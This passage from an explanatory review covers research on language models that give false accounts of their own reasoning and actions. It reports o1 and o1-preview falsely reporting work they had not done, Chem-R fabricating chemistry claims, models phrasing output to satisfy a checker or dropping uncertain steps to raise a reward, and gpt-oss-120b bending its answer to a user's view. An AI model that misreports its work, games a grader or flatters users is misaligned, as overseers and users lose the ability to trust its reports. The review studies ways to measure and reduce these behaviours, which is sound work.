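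They then compared o1 with o1-preview, which they believed had not gone through the reinforcement-learning stage. They collected about 30 replies from each model to each of five versions of the prompt. In their text, the rate of false reports is 27% for o1 and 6.7% for o1-preview, but the figures in their table imply much higher rates, at 123 of 150 replies (82%) and 61 of 151 (40%). The difference between the models depended on the prompt. One version produced 30 false reports from o1 and 9 from o1-preview, while another produced 28 and 22.

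The argument predicts the higher rate for o1, but the two models may also have differed in other training. Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the reward model had scored false reports higher than true ones. Halstead and Westover also suggest that the models may have misunderstood how the honesty rule applied, or taken the request to check about 2,500 divisors as too absurd to be serious.

o1-preview also didn't follow the pattern seen in o3-mini. It made 3 and 9 false reports with the two prompts that strongly hinted the number was prime, 12 with a weaker hint, and 15 and 22 with no hint. The prompts differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean test of confidence, but the results don't support the idea that confidence encourages false reports.

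Even if the argument is right, it explains how a false report could earn a better score without improving the answer. In these tests the users saw the report after the answer, and o3-mini's answer was nearly always wrong. In the formula for J, the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct. If the grader also reads the model's report on its work, the report affects the score too.

### Removing false claims from chemical reasoning

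Another way to test whether false claims are useful is to train a model to stop making them. If its accuracy doesn't fall, the retrained model doesn't need them. But the original model may have used them, because training can teach a substitute.

Li and colleagues did this with Chem-R, the chemistry model that often made false claims about functional groups. They measured the share of claims that were fabricated at four stages of training.

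| Stage | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before chemistry training | 34.7% |
| After supervised training on chemical reasoning | 22.1% |
| After reinforcement learning on answers only (Chem-R) | 22.6% |
| After reinforcement learning that required clean traces (Chem-R-Faithful) | 4.3% |

Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers left the rate almost unchanged. The formula for J predicts this result if the claims mostly have no effect on the answer, and the result is consistent with the earlier finding that corrupting the claims rarely changed the answer.

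The researchers trained Chem-R-Faithful by giving a correct answer its accuracy reward only if their checker found no fabricated claims in the trace. They added smaller rewards for correct formatting and for naming functional groups that were actually present, and a further reward for avoiding errors in general. After training on 80,000 examples, the model produced clean traces in about 84–91% of responses, depending on the task type, with no measurable loss of accuracy.

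The true claims that replaced the false ones may not have been part of the model's reasoning either. Chem-R-Faithful wrote its complete answer in the trace in 22% of responses, up from 14% for Chem-R. Li and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to commit to a molecule early and then describe it. On most tasks, the checker accepts a claim that matches the model's own answer, so describing that answer is an easy way to earn the reward even if the answer is wrong.

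Chem-R-Faithful also relied more on its drafts than Chem-R did. Replacing the draft with a wrong molecule made 31.9% of its correct answers wrong, compared with 11.4% for Chem-R. Corrupting the names of functional groups made only 1.8% wrong, compared with 5.7% for Chem-R. Chem-R-Faithful's claims about functional groups were more often true but, if anything, affected its answers less.

Accuracy did not fall, which is good evidence that the model could do these tasks without the false claims. The evidence would be stronger with a control model trained for as many extra steps on answers alone, because the extra training could have hidden a small loss. The researchers also used the same checker for training and evaluation, so the model may have learned to phrase some false claims in ways that the checker misses. They did only one training run on one family of models, and call the result a proof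 of concept.

### Penalising flawed mathematics

In mathematics, removing flawed reasoning seems to have eventually improved accuracy. Ding and colleagues first penalized correct answers with flawed reasoning as much as wrong answers. With this penalty, Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially improved more slowly than with an outcome-only reward, but later did better on AIME 2024.

Flawed solutions may help a model learn while it can't yet produce sound ones. Penalizing them strictly leaves the model with few successes to learn from. This benefit is separate from any effect the false steps have on the answer they precede, because it comes from what the model learns after reaching a correct answer.

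Their final method gives 1 for a correct answer with sound reasoning, 0 for a correct answer with flawed reasoning, and −1 for a wrong answer. While wrong answers outnumber sound solutions, the average reward is below 0, so training still encourages flawed solutions that reach the right answer. Once sound solutions outnumber wrong answers, the average is above 0, and training discourages the flawed ones. With this reward, models gave fewer flawed responses and scored higher on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond than with an outcome-only reward, without writing longer responses.

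Some of the improvement may have come from the judge, which gave the models information about their reasoning that an answer key doesn't contain. When the researchers rewarded models for the proportion of steps before the first error, the models learned to leave out steps they were unsure of, and their progress stalled. A trace can therefore contain fewer false statements simply because it contains less of the working.

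### Training models to disclose what influenced them

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to remove misleading accounts of why a model gave its answer. They added cues to questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured one option. A second model read the first model's trace and predicted what the first model would have answered without the cue. Training rewarded traces that led to correct predictions. When a trace led to a wrong prediction, the first model rewrote it to state the cue's influence, and training also used the rewritten version.

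In one question, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last donut and said they thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b argued that the act was minor and answered no. After training, it still answered no, but it wrote that the act was unacceptable and that it would adjust its response to the user's view.

On MMLU questions with cues, training raised the second model's score by about 35 points out of 100. The score combines how often the model recognised that a cue had changed its answer with how often it recognised that one hadn't. Accuracy on the questions usually fell by 1 or 2 percentage points. Hase and Potts think a reward for correct answers could prevent this drop. In a separate test, they trained gpt-oss-120b on ARC, a set of science questions, and its accuracy there stayed at 98.5%. On 1,000 harder science and engineering questions outside the training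 data, accuracy went from 90.2% to 90.1%.

The misleading explanations therefore contributed little or nothing to accuracy. But the method rewards traces that make the model's behaviour predictable, and such traces can contain false facts or wrong calculations. The model may also keep following bad cues, as long as the trace shows that it does.

None of these experiments tested false reports of actions, such as claims to have run a program. Shao and colleagues banned Python itself, so their experiment couldn't separate the effect of such claims from the effect of writing programs. A better test would let the model write programs and estimate their results, but withhold the reward for a correct answer if the model presented an estimate as the output of a program it had run. If this model were as accurate as one trained for equally long with rewards for correct answers alone, its accuracy wouldn't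 depend on the false report, though it might still depend on the program and the estimate.
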